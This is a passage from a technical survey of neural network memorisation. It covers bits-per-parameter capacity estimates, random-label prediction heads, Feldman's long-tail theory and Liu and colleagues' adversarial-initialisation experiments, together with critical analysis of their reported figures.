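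Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the capacity of adapters with random sequences of 704 bits, mostly on a small language model of 2.2 million parameters. The base model was trained on Wikipedia text, so its predictions suited ordinary language, and encoding a random sequence with them took 1,165 bits on average. An adapter had to remove this excess before it could encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits.

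| What they trained | Trainable parameters | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| Adapter on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| Adapter on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| Adapter on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
| Adapter on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.39 |

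The last three columns give bits per trainable parameter. Training all the weights gave 3.95 bits, close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found with 32-bit numbers. This is good evidence that their figure doesn't depend on one team's code or settings. Adapters stored less per parameter, though the rank-16 adapter came within 14% of full training.

The number of parameters alone doesn't determine how much an adapter can hold. The MLP and attention adapters in the table are about the same size, but the MLP adapter stored 1.5 times as much. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because an MLP layer acts directly on the position where the model makes its prediction, while an attention layer acts through averages over earlier positions.

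Adapters don't seem to rely on what the frozen model has learned in order to memorise data. A rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter on a model with random frozen weights, against 2.80 on the Wikipedia model, but the random model's outputs were so small that it could never give any token a probability above about 2%. When Tan and colleagues added one trainable number to scale the outputs of each model, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model and 2.96 on the Wikipedia model.

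They also planted random codes among the training examples of an ordinary task, which is like giving a few examples random labels. Standard fine-tuning, which trains the model on the correct answers, stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model only when it produces a correct answer, stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed the codes.

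### Why the figures differ

| Study | Network | What it stores | Longest training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | Recurrent | Two-class labels | Millions of steps | about 5 |
| Morris and colleagues | GPT-style | Random sequences | 1 million steps | 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | GPT-style, with adapters | Random sequences | 256,000 steps | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Song and Ye | Tiny Transformers | One label per input | 5,000 epochs | 0.785 |

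Training time explains part of the spread. Tan and colleagues' figure for full training rose by 30% between 16,000 and 256,000 steps and was still rising slowly at the end. Song and Ye trained for at most 5,000 epochs on 9,300 examples, or about 95,000 steps, and stopped a run early if the loss did not improve for 100 epochs.

Training settings also affect measured capacity. Song and Ye trained with dropout and strong weight decay to match their division experiments, and Arpit and colleagues had found that dropout makes noise harder to memorise. Tan and colleagues used neither in their capacity runs. Collins and colleagues tuned their networks to store as much as possible, which may be why their figure is the highest. A poor step size can reduce measured capacity to zero. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, an attention adapter stored 0.53 bits per parameter at one step size and nothing at a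 step size three times as large.

The studies also count memorised bits differently. Suppose two random sequences would each take 704 bits to encode without a model, and a model encodes one in 400 bits and the other in 900. The formula for $M(D)$ counts a saving of 304 bits for the first and nothing for the second. Song and Ye's rule subtracts the 196 bits lost on the second, leaving 108. Their rule penalises a network for being confidently wrong, which is likely to happen when the dataset is too large for it to memorise. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' rule counts nothing for a dataset unless the network fits it perfectly.

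The task probably matters as well, since Song and Ye's networks learned a single label of about 7 bits for each input, while Morris and colleagues' networks learned hundreds of bits per sequence. No one has changed these factors one at a time in the same network, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the gap between 0.785 and 3.6 bits per parameter.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters at all. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, they trained one-layer Transformers on random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object. With careful tuning and up to 40,000 passes over the data, the width needed to store $N$ facts grew only with the logarithm of $N$. They attribute the less favourable results of earlier work to short training and limited tuning.

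This result depends on which parameters Basareh and colleagues count. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts with 16,640 possible objects, or about 700,000 bits. The network that stored it had 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each subject, relation and object. Storing the dataset in those 4,617 parameters would take about 150 bits per parameter, far more than a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must be in the table. The table grows with the dataset and contained 99% of the network's parameters. When they counted every parameter, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for each of their six largest datasets, which is compatible with a constant rate.

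Their argument about training time is stronger. They cite earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which language models stored about 1 bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times and about 2 bits after 1,000 times. Morris and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps, so the model saw each sequence less often as the dataset grew, and a plateau may partly reflect too little training.

These figures are all lower bounds, because a longer run or a better optimiser might make the same network store more. The only firm upper bound is the size of the weights, since a 16-bit number can't hold more than 16 bits. For a GPT-style model stored in 16-bit numbers, the true capacity therefore lies between about 3.5 and 16 bits per parameter.

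### The 2016 test in the same unit

The random CIFAR-10 labels take about 166,000 bits, and the small Inception network that memorised them has 1,649,402 weights:

$$\frac{166{,}000}{1{,}649{,}402} \approx 0.10 \text{ bits per parameter}$$

This is about an eighth of Song and Ye's rate and a thirty-sixth of the rate that Morris and colleagues found. At 0.785 bits per parameter, the network could hold random labels for about 390,000 images, and at 3.6 bits for about 1.8 million. Both rates come from Transformers, so they are only a rough guide to a convolutional network, but CIFAR-10 clearly left most of the network's capacity unused. Zhang and colleagues came closer to the limit on ImageNet, where the random labels take 12.8 million bits. Inception v3 has about 24 million weights, so it had to store roughly half a bit per parameter to fit them all.

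Ordinary training may not use all of a network's spare capacity. The one-layer MLP in the 2016 experiment needed to store only 0.14 bits per parameter to fit every label, but it still didn't fit them all.

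## A second output that predicts random labels during ordinary training

Most random-label experiments replace the true labels, so they show how much a network can memorise rather than how much it memorises in ordinary training. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) keeps the true labels and also gives each training image a random one. A small extra output layer learns to predict the random label from the network's internal representation of the image. It can do this well only if the representation distinguishes individual images, because the random labels are unrelated to anything the images share.

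### Two heads on one network

A classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer, the classification head, turns the features into a probability for each class. The extra layer, or random-label head, uses the same features to give a probability for each of $n$ possible random labels. For an image with true class $y$ and random label $r$, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\log p_y \qquad\qquad L_{\text{rnd}} = -\log \hat{p}_r$$

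where $p_y$ and $\hat{p}_r$ are the probabilities that the heads give to the right answers. Training lowers $L_{\text{class}}$ by changing the classification head and the layers that compute the features. It lowers $L_{\text{rnd}}$ by changing the random-label head alone, because the gradient stops there. The rest of the network therefore trains as it would without the extra head and gets no information about the random labels.

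Becker and colleagues can also train the features to hide the random labels. To do this they add a penalty to the loss for the feature layers, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\log(1 - \hat{p}_r)$$

The penalty is 2.3 when the head gives the random label a probability of 0.9, and 0.01 when the probability is 0.01. The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but minimising that version would make the label easier to predict from the features. Training updates the head to predict the random labels and updates the features to prevent this.

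In *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric*, which describes an earlier version of the method, Becker and Risse (2024) found that reversing the sign of $L_{\text{rnd}}$ made training unstable, because the easiest way to lower the reversed loss is to learn nothing. They instead used a separate random-label head for each true class and pushed each head towards equal probabilities for all the random labels. This takes a lot of computation when there are many classes.

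### What the head recovers

The main test used a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them with a Transformer. Becker and colleagues trained it on ImageNet for 90 epochs with 100,000 random labels, so about 13 images shared each label and a random guess would be right 0.001% of the time. By the end, training accuracy on the true labels was about 93%, and the second output recovered about 70% of the random labels. The second output's accuracy began to rise slightly before epoch 20, when the gap between training and test accuracy opened.

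Low accuracy in the early epochs might only mean that the head had not trained for long enough. To check, the team saved the network after every epoch, froze its features and trained a new head on each saved copy. The early copies still gave low accuracy, and a head on an untrained network could not fit the labels. With 768 features and 100,000 labels, the head has 76.8 million weights, almost as many as the rest of the network, while the random labels take only 21 million bits to store. Despite its size, the head evidently needed features shaped by training to fit the labels.

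Even so, the head's accuracy measures how easily it can separate images, which is not quite the same as memorisation. A trained network might represent every image in detail, including images outside its training set. Fitting a head to random labels for unseen images would test this, but the published checks do not include it. The best evidence that the head tracks memorisation comes from runs with wrong labels on 10% of the ImageNet training images, which a network can fit only by memorising them. Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing (training towards slightly less than full confidence in the given class) lowered both the random-label accuracy and the training accuracy on the mislabelled images. Strong weight decay took both close to 0%. The same three regularisers lowered random-label accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

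Becker and colleagues also attached an output layer after each of the transformer's 12 layers. Random-label accuracy was nearly 0% after the first layer and high in the later ones. The later layers are computed from the first, so they can't hold more information about an image than it does, but a single output layer can't use that information until the network has processed it further.

### Hiding the random labels

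A strong enough penalty reduced random-label accuracy to the level of guessing on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100, but its effect on test accuracy varied.

| Network | Data | Where the penalty applies | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | ImageNet | Last layer | Up 1.5 points, to 68.5% |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet | Last layer, ten heads with different random labels | Up further, to 69.2% |
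| Vision transformer | ImageNet | Layer 8 only | Up by about as much as with the last layer |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet | All 12 layers | No gain |
| Convolutional network | CIFAR-100 | Last layer | Down |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | Last layer | Down |
| RoBERTa, a language model | Yahoo! Answers questions | Last layer | No gain |

The gain on ImageNet came with lower training accuracy, as one would expect if the network had stopped fitting some unusual images. On CIFAR-100, training accuracy stayed above 99.9% while test accuracy fell, even with a weak penalty. Both kinds of network got worse on CIFAR-100, so the results on the two datasets probably differ because of the data rather than the architecture.

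The penalty might have helped for some unrelated reason, such as changing the scale of the features. To test this, Becker and colleagues repeated the ImageNet runs with random labels that they reshuffled every epoch, which no head can learn. Test accuracy did not improve, and it fell when the penalty was strong. The gain therefore depends on each image keeping the same random label.

It is less clear how much memorisation the penalty removes. When the team froze the features of a penalised ImageNet network and trained a new head on them, the head recovered 14.65% of the random labels, against about 70% without the penalty. They take this as evidence that the penalty removed the memorisation rather than hiding it from the original head. Most of it seems to be gone, but 14.65% is still thousands of times better than guessing. The penalty had much less effect on an attacker who tried to tell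 from the network's outputs whether an image was in the training set. The attacker was right 64.3% of the time without the penalty and 62.3% with it, where guessing would give 50%.

Penalising only the last layer also shifted some of the memorisation to earlier layers, with random-label accuracy falling in layers 10 to 12 but rising in layers 2 to 6. Classification heads on every layer showed that the network also identified the true class in earlier layers, and test accuracy was higher at layers 10 and 11 than at layer 12. Penalising all 12 layers prevented the shift but also removed the gain in test accuracy. Becker and colleagues suggest that this is too harsh, because early layers may need image-specific details. Penalising layer 8 alone raised test accuracy even though random-label accuracy recovered in the following layers, so the gain can't depend simply on the total amount of memorisation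 in the network.

### Why rare examples are worth memorising

Becker and colleagues use the theory behind the memorisation score for single examples to explain why the penalty hurts on some datasets. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species seen from many angles, and most of these combinations are rare. Some subpopulations appear only once in the training set. If nothing else in the data predicts the label of such an image, a network can fit that label only by memorising it.

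Memorising it is useful if the subpopulation has a frequency of around $1/n$, because new images from it will turn up often enough to matter. If the image is a freak, memorising it gains almost nothing. A learner that has seen one example can't tell these cases apart, so its best policy is to memorise both. Feldman turns this into a lower bound:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of single examples not fitted})$$

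$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation. The chance that the subpopulation appears exactly once among $n$ examples is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear once. It is also the average share of new examples the learner risks getting wrong if it doesn't fit a subpopulation's only example.

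In Feldman's numerical example there are 50,000 subpopulations and $n = 50{,}000$ training examples, and the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. Fitting none of these examples raises the error by $0.17 \times 0.47$, or about 8 percentage points. With ten classes, a learner would guess about a tenth of them correctly, which reduces the increase to Feldman's figure of about 7 points. The best possible error in this example is about 15%.

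The argument also makes it worthwhile to memorise a wrong label when the image is the only one of its kind, as long as that label is still the most likely one. Memorising the label of a mislabelled frog among hundreds of similar frogs is not worthwhile, because the right label can be learned from the others. Feldman also answers an objection based on the 2017 experiments of Arpit and colleagues, in which regularised networks fitted noise less well with little loss of test accuracy. Almost all of those networks fitted the true training labels nearly perfectly while their test accuracy was at most 78%, so they were still memorising.

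Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on real images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of each dataset and, for each image, compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images.

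They then looked for memorised training images that helped with particular test images, and found 1,015 such pairs on CIFAR-100. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the drop was on the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. This strongly supports the theory, but the most influential pairs were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, so some of the benefit of memorising on CIFAR-100 comes from how people collected the data.

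Memorised examples can also help with combinations that never occurred in training. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add three digits shown as images. The training data included handwritten characters that each appeared exactly once. Networks that processed each image separately and memorised the training data could handle new inputs containing two of these characters. Networks kept from memorising by strong weight decay did much worse.

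### Less data and wrong labels

On this basis, Becker and colleagues propose that suppressing memorisation helps when a dataset covers its classes well, because the features that images share then reflect the class itself. When coverage is poor, the shared features may be accidents of a small sample, and the network does better to match a new image to a similar one it has memorised. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class and CIFAR-100 has 500, which fits the main results.

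They trained the transformer on between 5% and 100% of ImageNet, and the penalty improved test accuracy only when most of the data was available. This is the more informative of their two main tests, because if memorisation were simply harmful, as the traditional view holds, the penalty should help most on the smallest datasets. In the other test, giving wrong labels to between 10% and 40% of the data made the penalty much more useful, but both views predict that. A third run used a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few images. With a strong penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while results for larger classes were mixed.

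The language-model run fits the proposal less well, because the penalty gave no gain even though Yahoo! Answers has 1.4 million training questions in only ten classes, far more per class than ImageNet. The number of examples per class is only a rough guide to coverage, since a class such as "health" contains many kinds of question, but the proposal includes no way to measure coverage in advance.

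Becker and colleagues ran 50 training runs on CIFAR-100 and recorded how often the head recovered each image's random label. These rates were stable for each image but had a correlation of only 0.08 with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores. Becker and colleagues reply that the score measures whether a network can predict an image's class from the other images. Two near-identical images, for instance, get low scores even if the network memorises both. Another reason may be that a trained network, as Feldman and Zhang found, places memorised images close to others of the same class in its features, which could make those images no easier for a random-label head to single out. Either way, the penalty does not specifically target the rare examples in Feldman's theory.

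### Rademacher complexity and the size of the head

Becker and colleagues propose the random-label head's accuracy as a practical substitute for Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best model in a class can fit random labels. They trained convolutional networks of different widths only on random labels, and trained the same designs on true labels with a random-label head. Across widths, the head's accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with the accuracy of the networks trained only on random labels, so the head ranks networks of one design by capacity much as the direct test does.

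The head's accuracy on random labels rises during training and falls under a penalty, but the architecture's Rademacher complexity stays the same, so lowering the accuracy doesn't tighten the classical guarantee. Becker and Risse thought the lack of any gain on CIFAR-100 contradicted what the classical bounds suggest, but a bound limits how large the error can be and doesn't imply that a less complex model will do better.

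The number of random labels also makes a large difference. Rademacher complexity uses two labels, but a linear classifier with 768 weights can fit only about 1,500 arbitrary yes-or-no answers. On 1.28 million images, a two-label head would therefore barely beat guessing, whatever the network had memorised. Each additional label gives the head another 768 weights. On CIFAR-100, random-label accuracy first fell as the number of labels grew, because guessing became harder, and then rose to nearly 100%. A head with 1,024 labels could fit only small subsets of CIFAR-100, but a larger head fitted all 50,000 images.

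The 70% on ImageNet therefore depends partly on the head. Becker and colleagues suggest that the figure stays below 100% because the network lacks the capacity to memorise the whole dataset, but it rose when every image had its own label, which makes the head about 13 times larger. Head size also makes it harder to interpret the runs on parts of ImageNet, where random-label accuracy was higher with less data. With 5% of the images and 100,000 labels, there are more labels than images, so higher accuracy there need not mean that the network memorised more.

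Researchers who study language models have used random labels to measure how much the extra layer can memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in a vocabulary one of 45 random labels and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from a language model's features. A linear probe reached 71.2% accuracy and a probe with one hidden layer reached 92.8%, although both were about 97% accurate at naming real parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang attributed the random-label accuracy to the probe's own ability to memorise. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on this kind of test dropped substantially when the language model had random weights, so the features matter as well as the probe.

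## Starting from a network that has fitted random labels: the adversarial initialisation

In a linear model, SGD that starts from unusual weights can reach an exact fit that generalises worse. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2020), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, found a similar effect in deep networks. They trained networks on random labels, then used the resulting weights as the starting point for training on the true labels. With SGD but no data augmentation, $\ell_2$ regularisation or momentum, these networks fitted the true training labels perfectly but did much worse on new images than networks that had started from ordinary random weights. Adding all three measures removed the gap.

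The experiment tests a popular explanation of why deep networks generalise. Networks that SGD trains from different random weights tend to generalise about equally well, and many researchers credited a bias of SGD towards simple solutions. If that bias is strong enough, SGD should avoid bad global minima from almost any starting point. The trivial exception is a start exactly at a bad global minimum, where the loss cannot fall any further and SGD stays there. Even then, SGD does move if the labels get fresh noise at every step, as Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) proved in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for a bad start that anyone could construct from the unlabelled images alone. They call it an adversarial initialisation, although no attacker is involved.

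### Two clouds of points

Their small illustration uses two well-separated clouds of 50 points in a plane, one for each class. A network with two layers of 100 ReLUs learns to classify the points, and its decision boundary is the line where the predicted class changes. Starting from random weights and training on the true labels, SGD puts the boundary roughly midway between the clouds, so the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, is close to the largest possible. With random labels, the boundary winds around individual points and passes very close to many of them.

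The team then continued training that second network on the true labels. It soon classified every point correctly, but its boundary stayed contorted and its margin small, because SGD had changed the boundary only as much as it needed to fit the training points. When the team added weight decay and noisy copies of each point, SGD returned to a simple boundary with a wide margin.

### Building the bad start

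For real images, the procedure has five steps:

1. Make $R$ copies of every training image.
2. In each copy, set a random $N$% of the pixels to zero.
3. Give each copy its own random label.
4. Train a network from ordinary random weights on all the copies, using vanilla SGD, until it reaches 100% training accuracy.
5. Use the resulting weights as the starting point for training on the original images with their true labels.

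The copies make the task harder than the 2016 one. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so with $N = 10$ each copy loses about 102 of them, and two copies of the same image differ in about 184 pixels. One copy may be labelled "frog" and the other "ship". To fit both, the network has to use which pixels are missing, so its predictions must change within a very small distance of every training image.

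A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper asked whether blanking the pixels was essential. The team replied, in a response published with the reviews, that it was not and that adding noise had similar effects. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, a report for a 2021 reproducibility challenge, Coelho, Carvalho and colleagues repeated part of the study and noticed that the original code zeroes only one of each chosen pixel's three colour values. The copies therefore have coloured specks instead of black ones, which probably matters little.

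Liu and colleagues expected the random labels to use up some of the network's learning capacity, but the bits-per-parameter measurements make that unlikely. Ten copies of CIFAR-10 carry 500,000 random labels, or about 1.7 million bits. ResNet18, one of the networks they used, has about 11 million weights, so the labels take up 0.15 bits per weight, well below the 0.785 to 3.6 bits that researchers have measured in Transformers. The network can also overwrite the random labels later. The harm more likely comes from the weights' position at the start of the second round of training.

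### Results on real images

The team tested four convolutional networks (VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet40) on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 (90,000 training and 90,000 test images) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet with about 123,000 training images). They shrank the ImageNet pictures to 32 by 32 pixels to save time, which lowered ordinary test accuracy from 96% to 87%. They ran each combination five times with different random seeds. On CIFAR the step size was 0.1 for 150 epochs, 0.01 for the next 100 and 0.001 for the last 100.

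Vanilla SGD fitted the true training labels about equally fast from both initialisations, except that DenseNet40 stopped slightly short of 100% training accuracy on some datasets. Test accuracy was lower from the adversarial initialisation, by up to 40% on CIFAR-100 and by less for DenseNet40.

For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the team also tried every combination of the three measures that vanilla SGD leaves out. The table gives test accuracy. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

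| Added to vanilla SGD | Random start | Adversarial start | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% | 28.8 |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% | 4.0 |
| $\ell_2$ regularisation | 87.4% | 83.2% | 4.2 |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% | 0.2 |
| Augmentation and $\ell_2$ | 94.7% | 94.2% | 0.5 |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% | 0.7 |
| $\ell_2$ and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% | 0.1 |
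| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.0 |

With nothing added to the training, the adversarial initialisation made a ResNet that is otherwise a good image classifier hardly better than the three-layer MLP from the 2016 experiment, which scored 52% on the test set. Both ResNets fit all 50,000 training images, so two global minima of the same network on the same data can differ by almost 29 points in test accuracy.

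In the table, the three regularisation measures together add 10.5 points from a random start and 39 from the adversarial start. The smaller gain fits reasonably well with Zhang and colleagues' 2016 description of regularisation as an aid to tuning, but the larger one fits it less well.

Liu and colleagues summarise the table by saying that each measure alone largely restores test accuracy, and that any two make it independent of the start. Their numbers don't quite support this. Momentum alone leaves a gap of 0.2 points, about as large as the variation between runs, so it already makes accuracy independent of the start without a second measure. Augmentation with $\ell_2$ regularisation leaves a gap of 0.5 points, which is small but about three times the variation between runs. With $\ell_2$ regularisation alone, accuracy from the adversarial start varied by 3.7 points between runs, against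 less than one point in every other row, so it seems to help some runs more than others.

Coelho and colleagues rewrote the experiment in a different programming framework and ran ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, training 35 networks in all. Their accuracy curves closely matched the original ones, so the main effect doesn't depend on one team's code. They only had enough computing time to run the top and bottom rows of the table, so the result for momentum alone still comes only from the original five runs.

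They also objected to the term "global minimum" and preferred "local minimum", since 100% training accuracy doesn't prove that the loss is as low as it can be. Strictly, neither term fits, because with the usual classification loss, a network that gets every training image right can always lower its loss further by scaling up its outputs. The argument depends only on both networks fitting the training labels perfectly.

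### Copies, norms and robustness

The number of copies $R$ controls how bad the initialisation is. As Liu and colleagues increased $R$ on CIFAR-10, the test accuracy of vanilla SGD fell quickly at first and then more slowly. SGD with all three measures had the same test accuracy for every $R$ they tried. Very large values are slow to build, because the time needed grows in proportion to $R$.

They also compared the final networks on quantities that often go along with poor generalisation. Vanilla SGD from the adversarial start ended with larger weight norms than vanilla SGD from a random start. Training with all three measures gave smaller norms from either start. The direction of these results is more credible than the size. For the Frobenius norm of ResNet18 (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), Coelho and colleagues measured about $10^5$, while the original plot shows about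 $10^{50}$. With 11 million weights, a norm of $10^{50}$ would require typical weights far larger than a 32-bit number can hold, so the plot must show something else, perhaps a product over the layers. Coelho and colleagues could not match the original results for two other norms either.

To test robustness, Liu and colleagues shifted each pixel of a test image slightly in the direction that raises the loss, a standard way of making adversarial examples. This is the only part of the study that involves such examples. ResNet50 networks trained with vanilla SGD from the adversarial initialisation were easier to fool this way than the others. This fits the toy example, in which the contorted boundary runs close to the training points.

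### An earlier construction

Two years earlier, Liao, Miranda and colleagues at MIT had already trained networks on corrupted labels and then on true ones, in *Classical generalization bounds are surprisingly tight for Deep Networks* (2018). The fourth NeurIPS reviewer pointed this out, and Liu and colleagues replied that they had not known of the work. The MIT group randomly swapped a share of the CIFAR-10 labels among the images, trained a small five-layer convolutional network on them for 30 epochs, and then trained it on the true labels for 80 epochs. They compared runs using the saved network from each with the training loss closest to 0.006. All these networks classified every training image correctly, but test error rose with the share of swapped labels, from just over 30% with none to about 40% with all of them. They credit the idea to Xavier Boix.

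In their reply to the reviewers, Liu and colleagues said that the MIT memo used only partly corrupted labels and reported the test loss, not the classification error. Both statements are wrong, since the memo's plots go up to full corruption and include the classification error. They were right that the MIT group did not make copies with conflicting labels and trained for a fixed number of epochs rather than until the network had fitted the random labels. The resulting damage was about a third as large. The MIT group also did not study how a network recovers from such a start, which is the main subject of the 2020 paper. When the reviewer asked whether regularisation would also help in the MIT setting, Liu and colleagues ran the experiment and found that regularisation removed the effect completely.

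The MIT group had a different aim, which was to show that classical generalisation bounds still work. In a network of ReLUs without biases in its later layers, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number $\rho$ multiplies the output by $\rho$. If each layer's weights $W_k$ are $\rho_k$ times a matrix $\tilde W_k$ of norm 1, then

$$f(W_1, \dots, W_K; x) = \rho_1 \rho_2 \cdots \rho_K \; f(\tilde W_1, \dots, \tilde W_K; x)$$

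Scaling up the weights therefore lowers the training loss of a network that already classifies every image correctly, without changing any of its answers. Liao and colleagues removed this effect by dividing each layer by its norm before measuring the loss. After this rescaling, the networks' training and test losses were nearly equal and lay almost exactly on a straight line, even for a network trained on random labels. They present this as evidence against the claim in the title of the 2016 paper.

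The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the rescaled networks have tiny outputs. For an MNIST network, the average output for the most likely class was 0.027. If the other nine outputs are 0, a correctly classified image has a loss of 2.279 and a misclassified one has 2.305, while guessing gives 2.303. Training and test loss therefore can't differ much, whatever the classification error. For example, the network trained on random labels has zero training error and chance-level test error, but its two rescaled losses almost agree.

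In another experiment in the memo, the MIT group skipped the random labels and drew the ordinary starting weights from a wider distribution. Larger starting weights also led to worse test accuracy at the same training loss, so random labels may do some of their harm by making the weights large.

### How far the weights moved

Liu and colleagues explain their results by distance. They say that vanilla SGD stays near the adversarial start and makes only the repairs it needs, while the three added measures drive the network far away from it. They define the distance from starting weights $W_1$ to final weights $W_2$ as

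$$d(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 - W_2 \rVert}{\lVert W_2 \rVert}$$

For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, vanilla SGD moved 0.207 from the adversarial initialisation, while SGD with all three measures moved 12.4, about sixty times as far. For VGG16 on Restricted ImageNet, the distances were 0.172 and 83.

Since the formula divides by the size of the final weights, a network whose weights merely shrink also gets a large distance. Suppose the starting weights have norm 13.4 and the final weights point in exactly the same direction but have norm 1. Then $d = 12.4/1 = 12.4$. In fact, a value of 12.4 always means a large reduction in size. By the triangle inequality, $\lVert W_1 - W_2 \rVert$ lies between $\lVert W_1 \rVert - \lVert W_2 \rVert$ and $\lVert W_1 \rVert + \lVert W_2 \rVert$, which gives

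$$d - 1 \;\le\; \frac{\lVert W_1 \rVert}{\lVert W_2 \rVert} \;\le\; d + 1$$

So the final weights were between 11.4 and 13.4 times smaller than the adversarial initial weights. The figure of 12.4 almost entirely measures this shrinkage and gives hardly any information about whether the weights changed direction.

Dividing by the norm of the starting weights gives a fairer comparison. The distance with all three measures then falls from 12.4 to between 0.93 and 1.09, and the distance for vanilla SGD is between 0.17 and 0.26. Vanilla SGD still moves much less, so that part of the explanation holds, but the ratio is about five, not sixty. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, also divide by the starting weights and note that the choice of distance metric affects the order of magnitude. They found a distance of 1.03 for a ResNet-18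 that they trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights at a fixed step size of 0.1. By this metric, regularised training from the adversarial start moves the weights no further than ordinary training.

The original formula has the opposite weakness. If the final weights are much larger than the starting ones, $d$ is close to 1 whichever way they moved. Liu and colleagues found that vanilla SGD moves the weights a distance of about 0.9 from a random start whether it is fitting true or random labels, and inferred that bad solutions lie close to almost every starting point. But the weights did grow. The reported distances from the random and the adversarial start to the same final network imply that the adversarial weights of ResNet18 were between 2.3 and 4.6 times as large as the random ones, so a value near 0.9 is roughly what one would expect anyway.

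### Weight size and step size

ResNet18 uses batch normalisation, so the size of its weights matters mainly because it changes the relative size of the training steps. Multiplying the weights of a normalised layer by 10 leaves the output unchanged, because the normalisation cancels the factor, but it makes the gradient ten times smaller. A step with the same step size $\eta$ is then ten times smaller while the weights are ten times larger, so the relative change in the layer is a hundred times smaller.

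On this reasoning, if all layers grew equally, the large weights of the adversarial start make each step of vanilla SGD 5 to 21 times smaller, relative to the weights, than it would be from random weights. That could be one reason vanilla SGD gets stuck. A weight penalty reverses the effect, and shrinking the weights by a factor of 11 to 13 makes the relative steps 130 to 180 times larger. The NeurIPS meta-reviewers warned that with batch normalisation, explicit regularisation can be interchangeable with the step size. They asked the team to clarify or test this, but the published paper reports no such test.

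Weight decay also does something that doesn't depend on batch normalisation. In a linear model, plain SGD can't remove the part of the starting weights at right angles to the data, but weight decay multiplies that part by $1 - \eta\alpha$ at every step. With the team's settings of $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.0005$, and 391 steps per epoch, the first 150 epochs multiply it by

$$(1 - 0.00005)^{58{,}650} \approx 0.053$$

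so only about a twentieth of it is left. Data augmentation can help in a linear model too, since altered copies of the images point in new directions and leave less of the starting weights untouched. Momentum can't, because it only adds up past gradients, which have no component at right angles to the data. Yet in the ResNet18 experiments, momentum repaired the damage best of the three.

### Does explicit regularisation deserve the credit?

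The paper's abstract attributes the recovery from the adversarial initialisation to explicit regularisation, which it says plays "a far more important role" than researchers had understood. Momentum doesn't fit that account, because it adds no penalty to the loss and no altered images to the data, and researchers usually treat it as part of the optimiser. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, count weight decay as explicit regularisation, and early stopping, small batches and even dropout as implicit. They look for implicit regularisation in the difference between a network's weight updates and the gradient of its loss, and momentum creates such a difference. Liu and colleagues do list momentum separately from regularisation in their conclusion.

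Momentum keeps a running sum $a_t$ of past gradients and moves the weights along it:

$$a_{t+1} = m\,a_t + g_{t+1}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,a_{t+1}$$

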